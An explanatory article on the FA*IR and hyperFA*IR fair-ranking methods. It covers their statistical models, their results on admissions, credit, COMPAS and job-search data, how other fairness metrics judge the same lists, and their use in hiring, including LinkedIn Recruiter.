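The number of protected candidates in the top j then follows *Wallenius' non-central hypergeometric distribution*. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary hypergeometric model.

They choose ω so that the first draw meets the target:

ω · n_p / (ω · n_p + n − n_p) = ρ.

Multiplying out gives ω · n_p · (1 − ρ) = ρ · (n − n_p), and therefore

ω = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] · [(1 − p)/p].

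An employer with 5 women among 20 applicants might set a target of 40% women. The weight is then (0.4/0.6) × (0.75/0.25) = 2, so each woman is twice as likely to be drawn as each man. A single test of the top 10 at a threshold of 0.1 requires one woman under the unweighted model and two under the weighted model. A binomial test with p = 0.4 also requires two. Path counting still works with these weights.

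The weighted and binomial models differ more when the list uses up much of the protected group. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues use a pool of 100 people, 30 of them protected, with a target of 50%. This gives each protected person a weight of 70/30, or 2.33. If the first ten places contain five protected people, the weighted model's probability that the next person is protected falls from 50% to 47%. If they contain none, it rises to 54%. In the binomial model, the probability stays at 50% in both cases.

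The table gives the approximate number of protected people each model produces on average.

| Places filled | Weighted draws | Coin tosses at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50 | 21 | 25 |
| 60 | 24 | 28 |
| 80 | 29 | 30 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 |

With weighted draws, the protected share starts at the target and gradually falls to the pool's 30%. Coin tosses keep it near 50% until the protected group runs out, usually around place 60. In about 99% of coin-toss lists, the last 20 places all go to non-protected people.

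### Should the target fade?

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues favour letting the target fade, partly because this avoids filling the bottom of the list with one group. They argue it reduces the risk of discrimination against people outside the protected group and could make affirmative action more acceptable. The Complexity Science Hub also presents this approach as an alternative to rigid quotas, which US courts restrict in university admissions.

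A fixed target can also produce odd results in a small pool. Suppose 50 people are selected, including 63% of the protected people in the pool (19 people) and 44% of the others. A single binomial test at a 50% target gives a p-value of 0.06, so the list fails at a threshold of 0.1 for having too few protected people. The p-value under weighted draws is about 0.2, so the list passes.

But an organisation that has promised half its places to a group needs a target that covers all the places, not just the first one. With a weight of 2.33, a conference that admits 50 people from this pool should expect about 21 from the protected group, four fewer than it promised. Both models treat the 50% as an average, so if the conference needs at least 25 people from the group every time, it should impose that minimum directly.

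If an average of 25 is enough, the organisers could keep the weighted model and set ω to about 4, which matches the target at place 50. The first place would then go to a protected person 63% of the time, which may be harder to defend than an even chance. The organisers therefore have to decide whether the 50% applies to the first place or to the whole group they admit.

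## What did the method do on real admissions, credit, court and job-search data?

Zehlike and colleagues tried FA\*IR on ten lists in 2017. It raised the protected group's share in five of them, changed the order but not the share in a sixth, and did not change the other four. The largest increase was for borrowers under 35, from 24% to 50% of a list of 100. In a list of people with a low predicted risk of reoffending, the share of African Americans rose from 25% to 46%. The quality of that ranking fell by only 1.4% on the usual measure, but one person in the list dropped 319 places.

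### The 2017 experiments

Each experiment sorted people by score and kept the top k. The data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, covered about 18,000 people, and the researchers imagined choosing the 1,000 with the lowest risk for a pardon or a shorter sentence. They selected 100 of the 1,000 borrowers in German credit records. For the SAT, a US college admission test, they generated 1.6 million fictional test-takers from the published 2014 score distribution.

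The other three lists came from the XING searches for economists, market research analysts and copywriters. XING's own scores are secret, so the researchers created their own by multiplying each person's months of work and education by the number of times people had viewed their profile. This score doesn't reproduce XING's order well, so these three experiments can't show how FA\*IR would change what recruiters saw.

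The researchers compared FA\*IR with two other ways of ranking the same people. The first sorts them by score and ignores group membership. The second, published by Feldman and colleagues in 2015, adjusts the scores before sorting. It gives each protected person the score of the non-protected person who ranks equally high within their own group. If women are the protected group, a woman who outscores 90% of women gets the score of a man who outscores 90% of men.

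FA\*IR's targets were multiples of 10% near the group's share of the pool, with α = 0.1. The last two columns of the table give the result for FA\*IR first and score repair second.

| List | Protected group and its share of the pool | Share in score order | Target | Share after FA\*IR | Share after repair | NDCG | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, top 1,000 | African Americans, 51% | 25% | 50% | 46% | 51% | 0.986 / 0.978 | 319 / 393 |
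| COMPAS, top 1,000 | Men, 81% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 81% | 1.000 / 0.997 | 161 / 294 |
| COMPAS, top 1,000 | Women, 19% | 28% | 20% | 28% | 19% | 1.000 / 0.997 | 1 / 278 |
| Credit, top 100 | Under 25, 15% | 9% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 0.998 / 0.995 | 7 / 8 |
| Credit, top 100 | Under 35, 55% | 24% | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.991 / 0.985 | 30 / 36 |
| Credit, top 100 | Women, 69% | 74% | 70% | 74% | 69% | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0 / 8 |
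| SAT, top 1,500 | Women, 53% | 49% | 60% | 57% | 56% | 1.000 / 1.000 | 365 / 241 |
| XING, three full lists | Rarer gender, 28% to 43% | Same | 30% or 40% | Same | Same | 1.000 / 0.942 to 0.994 | 0 / 5 to 10 |

"Places lost" is the number of places dropped by the person whose score most exceeds that of someone ranked above them. Other people may have dropped further.

Zehlike and colleagues chose the protected groups for the experiment, with men protected in one COMPAS list and women in another. In real use, a law or a voluntary commitment would determine the protected group. They also write that women received lower credit scores, which is hard to reconcile with their results, where women make up 74% of the top 100 and 69% of the pool.

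The COMPAS list with women as the protected group shows why FA\*IR tests every prefix. Women had more than their share of the top 1,000, yet FA\*IR still changed the order, so some shorter prefix must have had too few women. The man with the largest loss dropped only one place, but a woman now above him scored lower than he did by 22% of the full scale. Score repair, which corrects an excess as well as a shortage, cut women's share from 28% to 19%.

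### Why FA\*IR often cost less than score repair

FA\*IR's lists stayed closer to score order than those produced by score repair in nearly every experiment. The two methods produced different protected shares in several lists, although Zehlike and colleagues describe the shares as the same. African Americans made up 46% of the COMPAS list under FA\*IR and 51% under score repair.

The gap comes from the minimum-count table. With a target of 50% and the published threshold of 0.0096, the top 1,000 must include at least 463 protected people, which explains the 46%. Borrowers under 35 likewise got exactly their minimum of 50 places. FA\*IR promotes nobody beyond the minimum, which is part of the reason it reduces ranking quality less.

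On the SAT list, however, the largest drop was smaller under score repair (241 places) than under FA\*IR (365), though score repair also put slightly fewer women in the top 1,500. Women were 53% of test-takers, and rounding the target up to 60% meant that FA\*IR required 855 women in the top 1,500, or 57%. A target of 50% would have required only 704, fewer than the score order already contained.

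Those drops in rank correspond to small differences in SAT score. The largest loss under either method works out to 40 points out of 2,400, and scores in the data come in steps of 10. When many people share each score, a small difference in points can separate two people by hundreds of places.

The fairest comparison is for borrowers under 25, because both methods put 15 of them in the top 100. FA\*IR's largest loss was 4% of the scale and score repair's was 17%, probably because score repair reorders the whole list, while FA\*IR intervenes only where a prefix has too few protected candidates. The XING results are consistent with this explanation, since FA\*IR left those lists unchanged and score repair reordered them without changing the overall shares.

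This experiment also appears to have skipped the adjustment for multiple tests, since 15 is the minimum at the unadjusted threshold of 0.1. The researchers had found no suitable adjusted threshold for a 20% target and 100 places. A threshold near 0.02, similar to those they published for higher targets at this length, would have required 12.

Zehlike and colleagues also tried higher targets for young borrowers, and report that the group's share can double from 15% to 30% with little loss. The 15% is the group's share of the pool. Its share of the top 100 by score was 9%, so 30% would be more than triple that.

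### What a near-perfect NDCG can hide

NDCG stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It is the discounted total described earlier, divided by the same total for score order:

NDCG = [Σ q_i / log₂(i + 1)] / [the same sum in score order].

Score order therefore gets 1. The employer's reordered list gets almost as much, despite N5's loss.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in COMPAS. Raising African Americans' share of the 1,000 places from 25% to 46% pushed about 210 other people off the list, and in the imagined use they would have lost the chance of a pardon. NDCG fell by 1.4%. When men were the protected group, about 40 people lost their places and one person still on the list dropped 161 positions, yet NDCG rounds to 1.0000.

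One reason is that the weights barely change far down the list. Suppose the person who dropped 319 places fell from 500th to 819th. Their weight would fall from 0.112 to 0.103. If everyone's scores were similar, that would reduce the total by about 0.007%, before counting the people who moved up. The other reason is that a newcomer with nearly the same score replaces almost all the value the displaced person contributed, though this does not compensate the displaced person.

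Yashwant and colleagues make a related point about hiring software, where a high average NDCG is compatible with systematically pushing one group down.

*Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) measured the NDCG of randomly shuffled lists from four datasets. The complete lists scored 0.79 to 0.98, so on some data a complete list can score 0.98 without being ranked well. The first 100 places alone scored 0.24 to 0.78. The 2017 COMPAS, credit and SAT results cover only the top of a larger pool, where a random order would score much lower, so a value of 0.986 does mean that the list kept most of its quality.

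### A simulation in which the true order is known

NDCG counts every departure from score order as a loss, even if the scores are biased. The 2017 experiments couldn't distinguish a real loss from a corrected error because they didn't measure later outcomes, such as whether the borrowers FA\*IR promoted repaid their loans.

Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2024), in *Fair Pairs*, avoided this problem by simulating people whose true skill they knew. They created 400 people in two groups of equal size and skill, then made one group look less skilled than it was. In each round, a program drew 80 people, paired them at random and picked winners according to apparent skill. After 500 rounds, several ranking methods each turned the wins and losses into a list, which FA\*IR then reordered.

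FA\*IR brought the lists closer to the true order and narrowed the gap in exposure between the groups. Combined with GNNRank, a ranking method based on neural networks, it gave the lowest overall error of any combination. EPIRA, another reordering method, also evened out exposure but didn't reduce the error, so balancing the groups doesn't automatically make a list more accurate.

Despite the improvement, FA\*IR widened the difference in error between the two groups. This may be partly because it never changes the order within a group, so it can't correct mistakes in how disadvantaged people are ranked relative to one another.

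The best results came from a target above 50%, and Ahnert and colleagues report those for 60%. A target above 50% can suit two groups of equal size because the required minimums are lower than the target share. At an adjusted threshold of about 0.013, roughly the value required for 400 places, a 50% target requires only about 84 disadvantaged people in the top 200. A 60% target requires about 105, which is much closer to an even split.

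I would put more weight on this result if the simulation hadn't assumed equal skill.

 
With groups that really differed in skill, the same reordering could move a list away from the true order.

Ahnert and colleagues also wanted to test FA\*IR on real judgements, using 6,123 photographs that people had compared by apparent age, but the Python version supports at most 400 places and crashed on the longer list. Ferrara's thesis reprints the simulation results and doesn't add a second experiment.

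### FA\*IR as a baseline for age and income

FA\*IR needs two groups, so using it for age or income requires a cutoff. Ferrara and colleagues avoid the cutoff by comparing every pair of people. Their measure for age is 1 if the older person ranks above the younger in half of all pairs, and 0 if this happens in all pairs or none. COMPAS in score order gets 0.72, which means a split of 64% to 36% when pairs of the same age are excluded.

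Their method, Fair Bubble Sort, swaps neighbours until the measure reaches a chosen level. They measure the reordering by summing the score gaps between all pairs whose order changed and scaling the total to lie between 0 and 1. To include FA\*IR in the comparison, they split each dataset at the median and treated the half that was rarer near the top as the protected group.

FA\*IR reached similar fairness to Fair Bubble Sort on four real datasets, but with substantially greater drawbacks. On simulated lists, it improved fairness only modestly.

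The comparison's setup favored the new method, because its fairness measure covers every pair in the list, while Ferrara and colleagues set FA\*IR's k to 400, about 2% of the 18,692 people in the largest dataset. They say they limited k because the work of calculating the minimum-count table grows exponentially with it. But the calculation in the 2017 paper takes only about k² steps for each trial threshold, and that paper includes thresholds for 1,500 places.

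The datasets also differ from hiring decisions. The COMPAS list puts the highest risk first, so a high rank is bad for the person. The credit list sorts people by the size of their loan, and the fourth dataset ranks communities by violent crime. In the law school data, the attribute to balance is the students' undergraduate grades. The experiment shows that splitting a continuous attribute in two loses information, but it is weaker evidence of how FA\*IR performs on the groups it was designed for.

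### Three university cohorts

In 2025, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues used the hypergeometric model to test rankings of students at an elite university that had recently admitted more people from low-income families through a government scholarship. They ranked three cohorts by grade point average and tested each complete list at α = 0.1.

| Cohort | Protected group | Pattern in the list | Whole-list p-value, hypergeometric | Binomial result |
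|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low-income students, 58% | Too few, except at the very top | 4.1% | Fails, with a higher p-value |
| Second | Low-income students, 32% | Close to their share throughout | Above 70% | Passes, also above 70% |
| Third | Women | Too many, except at the very top | 1.7% | Passes |

The first cohort had 56 students, and the adjusted threshold was 1.88%. About one in 24 random shuffles would produce a prefix as unlikely as the worst one in this list.

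In the third cohort, all the women appeared in roughly the first 70% of the list, leaving only men at the bottom. The binomial model accepts this because, as in the employer's pool, its coin tosses often use up one group before the end of the list.

The researchers chose the direction of each test after looking at the list, which makes a false alarm more likely. They used a one-sided test for the first cohort because the list showed too few low-income students, and a two-sided test for the second because that list showed no clear pattern. A two-sided test of the first cohort would give a p-value of at most 8.2%, twice the one-sided figure, so the list would still fail at the 10% level.

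With three cohorts, independent tests of fair lists at α = 0.1 would also produce at least one false alarm 27% of the time. Bonferroni's correction lowers the cut-off for each cohort to 3.3%, so the third cohort would still fail but the first would pass. The evidence that low-income students ranked too low is therefore fairly weak and comes from a single cohort.

The tests use only the students' order. A gap of one place counts the same whether the grades differ by a hundredth of a point or by a whole point. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues leave the use of actual scores to later work. They also had no information on how the students did after university.

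Other researchers can't easily check the results because the student records are private. But the code is public, and people can upload and test their own rankings on *Ranks of Disparity*, Complexity Science Hub's website about the method.

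## What can a pass or a fail show about fairness?

A failed test shows that the order of a list would be unusual if someone had shuffled the pool at random. The employer's list has a whole-list p-value of 4.0%, which is evidence that something other than chance moved protected applicants down. The cause could be a prejudiced interviewer, a score that undervalues these applicants' experience or a real difference in qualifications. The test can't distinguish between these causes because each could produce the same counts.

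A pass shows even less about fairness, because an employer who ranked applicants by lottery would pass about nine times in ten, despite ignoring everyone's qualifications. Unequal treatment can also cancel out. Ferrara's thesis describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the totals look even. To detect this, it proposes training a second program to guess each person's group from how much each feature contributed to their result. If the program guesses better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently.

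### Are the differences between groups justified?

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues start from a definition of fairness that says group membership must not "unjustifiably" influence positions. They then assume that any influence is unjustified, but note that this assumption would be wrong for a ranking by height, because men and women differ in height on average.

The same problem can arise in hiring. Suppose the job requires a driving licence, and only the top ten people on the employer's original list have one. Three of them are protected. If we shuffle only those ten, the first four places contain no protected applicant 17% of the time, and no other prefix of the list has a lower p-value. The list that failed at 4.0% now passes, even without a correction for multiple tests. Whether this clears the employer depends on whether the job really needs a licence.

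Ferrara's thesis includes a more general version of this comparison, called CONDOR, for auditors who know the candidates' features but not the scoring formula. It removes the parts of the ranking and of group membership that job-relevant features can predict, then tests whether what remains of the two is related. Someone has to decide which features count as job-relevant. Ferrara gives education as an example of a legitimate feature, but education can reflect earlier discrimination.

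The main argument for ignoring scores is that they may be biased. Gorantla and colleagues argue in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* that assessments of merit are noisy and can contain implicit bias, so they compare people only within groups. If an interviewer takes ten points off every protected applicant and the list is then sorted by score, a measure that treats the scores as correct will find nothing wrong. The prefix test doesn't use the scores, so it can still detect the effect.

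The argument against the test is that it replaces one doubtful assumption with another. It assumes that qualifications are spread evenly between the groups in every pool, which may be false for a particular job and set of applicants.

This objection is stronger against reordering than against testing because, if it is right, reordering could move better-qualified people down. An employer can treat a failed test as a reason to check how the interviewers scored people, and leave the list unchanged if the scores were sound. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues also write that reordering needs human oversight.

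Gorantla and colleagues also doubt that unconscious bias is systematic, and they criticize methods that model it as a fixed penalty for this reason. But their own method, like FA\*IR, keeps the order within each group, so it can't fully correct the list either if an interviewer marks down only some women.

Two other approaches use more information. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023) treats scores as uncertain estimates and uses that uncertainty to correct for past bias. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) compares people's later outcomes, such as job performance. If protected people consistently do better than the unprotected people ranked above them, whoever made the list probably undervalued the protected group. The test suits a lender or employer with years of records, but applicants who never got the job have no performance to measure.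 The paper's basic model also assumes that a person's rank doesn't affect the outcome.

### Is the pool the right comparison?

The hypergeometric test takes the pool as given, so it can't detect bias in how the pool was selected. Suppose 40 people applied, half of them protected, and a screening program removed 15 of the 20 protected applicants but only 5 of the others. The employer then ranks the remaining 20 people, 5 of them protected, and 2 of those 5 reach the top ten. The p-value for the top ten is exactly 0.5, so the ranking looks ordinary.

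The same test applied to the screening gives a p-value of 0.002. An auditor should therefore test each stage where people drop out, though this still misses anyone who was discouraged from applying.

Testing against an outside target can reveal the problem but may lead people to attribute it to the wrong stage. With a 50% target, a binomial test of the top ten gives a p-value of 0.055, so the list fails at a threshold of 0.1 even though the ranking step didn't favour anyone. Reordering the list also can't bring back the 15 people whom the screening program removed.

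Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, face the same difficulty because they usually take their target from the website's own results. Their example is a job site that refuses to list female software engineers. They recommend first checking how the site collects and selects profiles. Other researchers did one such check by posting two résumés that were identical except for gender, and found them next to each other in the results.

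A pool can also be too broad. If the employer advertises widely to attract protected applicants, and many of them lack the required licence, the list may fail the test because of the outreach. Limiting the pool to qualified people solves this, but someone must then also judge which qualifications are justified.

### Choosing the test after seeing the list

The p-values are valid only if the employer chose the group, the target and the number of places before looking at the ranking. Each half of the employer's pool has ten people. An employer who looks first and then tests whichever half seems worse off will reject 19.8% of random shuffles instead of 9.9%.

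The same freedom helps a company that wants to pass. Lowering the target from 40% to 30% was enough for two of the XING lists to pass, and a company could also test sex instead of age, or the top 20 places instead of the top 10. An outside auditor can prevent this by having the company commit to these choices in advance.

### How much can a short list hide?

When the target is 10% and the threshold is 0.1, a list can pass with no protected people in the first 21 places. The binomial probability of this is 0.9²¹, or 0.109, and the list fails if the 22nd place also goes to a non-protected person. With FA\*IR's adjusted threshold for 1,000 places, 0.0140, the first 40 places can contain no protected people. A finite pool makes little difference. If 10 of 100 applicants are protected, a list with none of them in the top 19 still passes a single hypergeometric test at 0.1.

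A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real disadvantage. Suppose that, at every place on the employer's list, each protected applicant is half as likely to be chosen next as each unprotected applicant. Protected applicants will then get an average of about 3.8 of the ten interviews instead of 5. The adjusted test rejects only 36% of these lists, so an employer with this bias would usually pass. In a pool of 200 applicants, half of them protected, a single test of the top 100 would detect the same disadvantage more than 95% of the time.

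Some groups, such as the earlier group of three people in a pool of 20, are too small for any result in the top ten to count as a failure. Ferrara calls this the "no-power zone". Reporting such a case as "too few people to test" would be more honest than reporting it as a pass.

In very long lists, by contrast, even a small gap can produce a low p-value. If 4,900 of the first 10,000 people are protected and the target is 50%, the p-value is about 0.023, although the gap is only one percentage point. Melucci (2024), in *A model of the relationship between the variations of effectiveness and fairness*, criticises tests like FA\*IR's because their results depend on group size and an arbitrary threshold. The dependence on size is deliberate, since small samples vary more, but it means a p-value can't replace the size of the gap. An auditor should report both.

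### What happens when the group labels are wrong?

Many organisations don't know who belongs to the protected group, because applicants haven't said or the law restricts asking. Some guess from names, addresses or photographs. US lenders and health insurers, for example, infer race from surnames and locations.

Random errors in the group labels tend to hide a disadvantage. If a fifth of the labels in each group are wrong, the employer's top ten will appear to contain 3.8 protected applicants on average instead of 3. A top ten with four protected applicants has a p-value of 0.328, well above any usual threshold.

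Errors in the group labels can do more harm once a program uses the labels to reorder people. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) studied this with a LinkedIn method that gives each group a fixed minimum share of every prefix. They simulated lists with known groups, changed some of the labels and reordered the lists. Fairness got worse as the labels became less accurate, and some reordered lists were less fair than the originals.

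They then tried labels from real inference tools on rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. Using labels from one name-based tool made the chess ranking less fair than leaving it unchanged. The tool labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white, which left Hispanic men with even less representation than before. Among the founders, all five men the tools labelled as Hispanic were white or Asian. The equestrian results were closer to those with accurate labels, though some groups were still disadvantaged.

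NDCG, the usual quality measure, stayed high whether or not the reordering achieved its aim. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels in these programs unless the labels are extremely accurate.

They didn't test FA\*IR, but it relies on labels in the same way. In the employer's reordered list, the first two applicants labeled as protected are in fourth and sixth place. If both labels were wrong, the first applicant who is actually protected would be in ninth place, and the list as labeled would still meet every minimum.

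It isn't always obvious which label is correct. The chess players reported their own gender, but paid workers labeled their race from photographs. Ghosh and colleagues mention that Airbnb deliberately uses perceived race because hosts discriminate by how guests look to them. An audit of a scholarship for a particular group would need self-reported labels.

Another approach uses probabilities instead of a single guess. In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) count someone with a 70% probability of being a woman as 0.7 of a woman, and limit each group's expected number in every prefix. In one simulation, the labels were wrong for 40% of the people they placed in the minority group and 10% of those they placed in the majority. On a scale where 1 means equal representation, the original order scored about 0.75. Three existing methods, under strict fairness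 settings, scored 0.68 or less, and their method scored about 0.81.

Wrong labels didn't always cancel out the benefit. When Mehrotra and Vishnoi inferred race and gender from chess players' names, every method improved on the original order. Their own method scored about 0.67, and the three existing methods scored about 0.61.

The probabilities can be wrong too. Of the chess players given more than a 75% probability of being non-white men, only 31% were. Even correct probabilities can't guarantee balance near the top. If everyone has a 50% chance of belonging to either group, the first two people will belong to the same group half the time, however the list is ordered. Stronger guarantees are possible further down the list, because the allowed excess among the top k people shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k.

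*Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses no group labels. It makes random variations of a ranking, most of them close to the original, and keeps the best by a chosen criterion. In a test with ten people, more randomness greatly reduced the number of unbalanced prefixes in very lopsided lists but slightly increased it in balanced ones. We would expect this, since more randomness brings any list closer to a shuffle. More randomness also discards more of the information about qualifications in the scores.

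### How would other measures judge the same list?

In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022), Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues compared eleven measures and found that most had only a few of the thirteen properties they considered useful. Which of several lists is rated fairest can also depend on the measure used.

The next table compares three orders of the employer's 20 applicants. The first is the list that FA\*IR repaired, with the bottom ten in the order P N P P N P P N P P. The second has five non-protected applicants, then all ten protected ones, then the other five. The third has one protected applicant, then all ten non-protected ones, then the other nine.

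| Measure | Repaired list | Protected in the middle | One protected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-list p-value, first ten places | 12.4% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| First position with less than a fixed half, rounded down | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| rND (0 is best) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Protected share of attention, logarithmic decline | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Protected share of attention, 10% less at each place | 38% | 44% | 33% |
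| Protected share of attention, 50% less at each place | 8% | 3% | 50% |
| Mixed pairs with the protected applicant higher | 26% | 50% | 10% |

Only the repaired list passes the prefix test at α = 0.1. The second list scores perfectly on rND and the pairwise count. The third list gives the protected group the most attention in two of the three calculations, although only one member of the group gets an interview.

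Kliachkin and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum share for each group at every prefix. If the minimum is half of each prefix, rounded down, all three lists fail, as do most random shuffles. Any list that meets this minimum also meets the employer's minimum-count table, but the repaired list meets the table without meeting this minimum.

With only 20 applicants, rND depends entirely on the count in the top ten. The employer's original list and FA\*IR's repaired list both score 0.4, so rND can't be used to detect the repair.

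Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, turn FA\*IR's one-sided test into a score by averaging the binomial p-values over all prefixes, where 1 is the fairest value. A list with all ten protected applicants in the first ten places would score 1 over those places. This is reasonable for a test for a shortage of protected applicants, but the average does not measure balance.

With the usual logarithmic weights, first place in a list of 20 gets 14% of the total exposure, or attention. The third list therefore scores well on exposure, even though one person receives most of the benefit and nine others are at the bottom. The measure suits a website where people browse, but it is misleading for an employer who gives ten candidates equal interviews.

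Sapiezynski and colleagues object that the logarithmic weights decline too slowly. Under these weights, the last eight places in a list of 100 would together get more attention than the first place alone. They prefer a geometric decline, in which each place gets 1 − λ times the attention of the place above.

Their *Viable-Λ test* checks whether any realistic λ brings a group's share of attention close enough to its share of the pool. In their hiring study, they allowed a gap of one standard error, which for the employer's pool means a share of attention between 39% and 61%. Only the second list passes at λ = 0.1, and only the third passes at λ = 0.5. If readers give everyone equal attention, every complete list passes, so the auditor has to know something about how people use the list. About 92% of 412 searches on a résumé site could count as fair for some plausible λ.

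Sapiezynski and colleagues criticise FA\*IR for ignoring how much attention each position gets, because it accepts any order that meets the minimums. Testing every prefix is useful when nobody knows how far people read. But the test doesn't give first place more weight than third, which matters on a site where most visitors click the first result.

The simplest pairwise measure takes every pair with one person from each group and counts how often the protected person ranks higher. The second list scores exactly 50% because the five non-protected applicants at the bottom offset the five at the top, yet an employer who interviewed only the top five would meet no protected applicants.

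Other versions account for qualifications. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) defines pairwise fairness as not systematically placing disadvantaged people below less-qualified members of the other group. Raj and Ekstrand describe a measure that compares how often each group's members rank above less-qualified people from the other group.

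By that measure, a list in score order is perfect if the scores are accurate, even if it fails FA\*IR's test. If the employer's original list is in score order throughout, there are 78 pairs in which the non-protected applicant has the higher score. FA\*IR's repair makes the list pass its test but less fair by this measure, because it reverses four of those pairs. Non-protected applicants then rank correctly in 95% of the 78 pairs, compared with 100% for protected applicants in the other 22.

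Exposure measures can conflict with FA\*IR for the same reason. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) calculate random mixtures of lists that can meet many conditions besides equal shares. One condition makes each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance, so a group with lower scores should get less exposure. FA\*IR sets the same minimum number of places for a group whatever its scores.

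According to Melucci, the best-known proofs that fairness conditions can conflict are about classification, and it is unclear how far they apply to rankings. The employer's list shows that a conflict can arise with only 20 people.

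## How is the method used in hiring and admissions, and what does the law allow?

An employer can use the prefix test to check a ranked list, or use FA\*IR to reorder it. In the United States, counting applicants by race or sex is generally lawful, but moving someone up a hiring list because of either usually isn't. EU law permits more reordering, mainly at the interview stage and between equally qualified people. The published accounts of FA\*IR and hyperFA\*IR don't describe any employer or university using them for real decisions, but LinkedIn has deployed a similar, stricter method.

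### Auditing a shortlist or an admissions list

An audit leaves every applicant's place in the ranking unchanged, and only the auditor needs the group labels. Reordering uses the labels to decide who gets which place. Auditing and reordering both start with the same choices.

| Choice | Recruiter's shortlist | Admissions office |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Applicants who meet the job's stated requirements | Complete applications to one programme |
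| Target | The group's share of that pool | The same, or a published commitment |
| Positions tested | Every place up to the last interview, if interviews follow the order | The last place offered, then each place on the waiting list |
| α | Low if the firm tests many lists a year | 0.1 is workable for one list a year |
| After a failure | Review the scoring before interviews start | Review the criteria, usually for next year's round |

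Suppose an admissions office has 500 applicants, 150 of them from low-income families, and 100 places. A random shuffle would give low-income applicants 30 places on average. Everyone admitted gets the same offer, so the order within the first 100 doesn't matter and a single hypergeometric test is enough. At α = 0.1, the list fails if 24 or fewer of the 100 come from low-income families. Order does matter on the waiting list, because the office makes those offers in sequence as other applicants decline. Path counting can skip the first 99 positions and test from position 100 onwards.

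An office that tests one fair list a year at α = 0.1 should expect at most one false alarm a decade. A recruiter who fills 200 vacancies a year could get 20 false alarms, so a lower α or a test of the combined total makes more sense there.

If a list fails the test, the recruiter should look at where the shortfall begins. In the employer's list of 20, it begins at fourth place, where N4 has four more points than P1. If those points come from a criterion irrelevant to the job, such as an unbroken career history, the employer can drop it for all 20 applicants and sort the list again. This may not move P1 up, whereas FA\*IR would do so in any case.

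### What software exists?

FAIRSEARCH, by Zehlike, Castillo and two co-authors, offers FA\*IR as open-source Python and Java libraries and through the Elasticsearch plugin described earlier. The package also includes DELTR, which trains a ranking model to give groups more equal exposure instead of correcting its output afterwards. The paper demonstrates the software on a public set of résumés and doesn't report any use by an employer.

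The public code for hyperFA\*IR accompanies a study of past university cohorts. The *Ranks of Disparity* website from Complexity Science Hub lets visitors rank candidates in an admissions scenario, and its "Explorer" mode has data on university admissions, job applicants and scholarships. The website is useful for learning the method, but neither it nor the study is a deployment. An organisation could be using the open-source code without having announced it.

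### LinkedIn's stricter rule

LinkedIn's system is the best-documented case of prefix-based reordering in real hiring. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how it works in LinkedIn Recruiter, a search tool for recruiters. For each search, the target is the gender split among all members who match the recruiter's criteria. If p is a gender's target share, the first j places must contain at least p · j people of that gender, rounded down, and should contain no more than p · j, rounded up.

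These limits don't allow for chance. With a 50% target, the rule would change the employer's top ten to N1, P1, N2, P2, N3, P3, N4, P4, N5, P5, and N6 and N7 would lose their interviews. FA\*IR's repair of the same list moves nobody out of the top ten.

LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of users, half of whom, chosen at random, saw reordered results.

| Measure | Original order | Reordered |
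|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum for each gender at every position | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-represented gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent, and messages with a positive reply | Baseline | Within 1%, not significant |

Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share. A value of −0.259 means the group had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. LinkedIn then extended the system to all Recruiter users worldwide.

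The improvement in the first two rows is expected, because the algorithm enforces almost exactly what those rows measure. The third row is more informative, because recruiters could have reacted to the new order by contacting fewer people. But it doesn't show whether recruiters contacted or hired more women.

Geyik and colleagues considered significance tests like FA\*IR's but preferred a fixed share because it was simpler to explain. For example, a recruiter who had seen the gender split for sales associates in Anchorage would find the same split in the top results. The researchers also chose to reorder candidates last, after applying business rules such as removing people who already work at the recruiter's company, because those rules could unbalance a list that had already been reordered.

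### Does a new order change whom people choose?

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested this with 1,079 online workers who acted as employers. They took three lists from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. Participants saw all ten candidates on one page and picked four, in order of preference, for each of three jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to TaskRabbit's order, a random order, or one produced by LinkedIn's rule with a target of 42% women.

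The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: reordered | All four: TaskRabbit | All four: random | All four: reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

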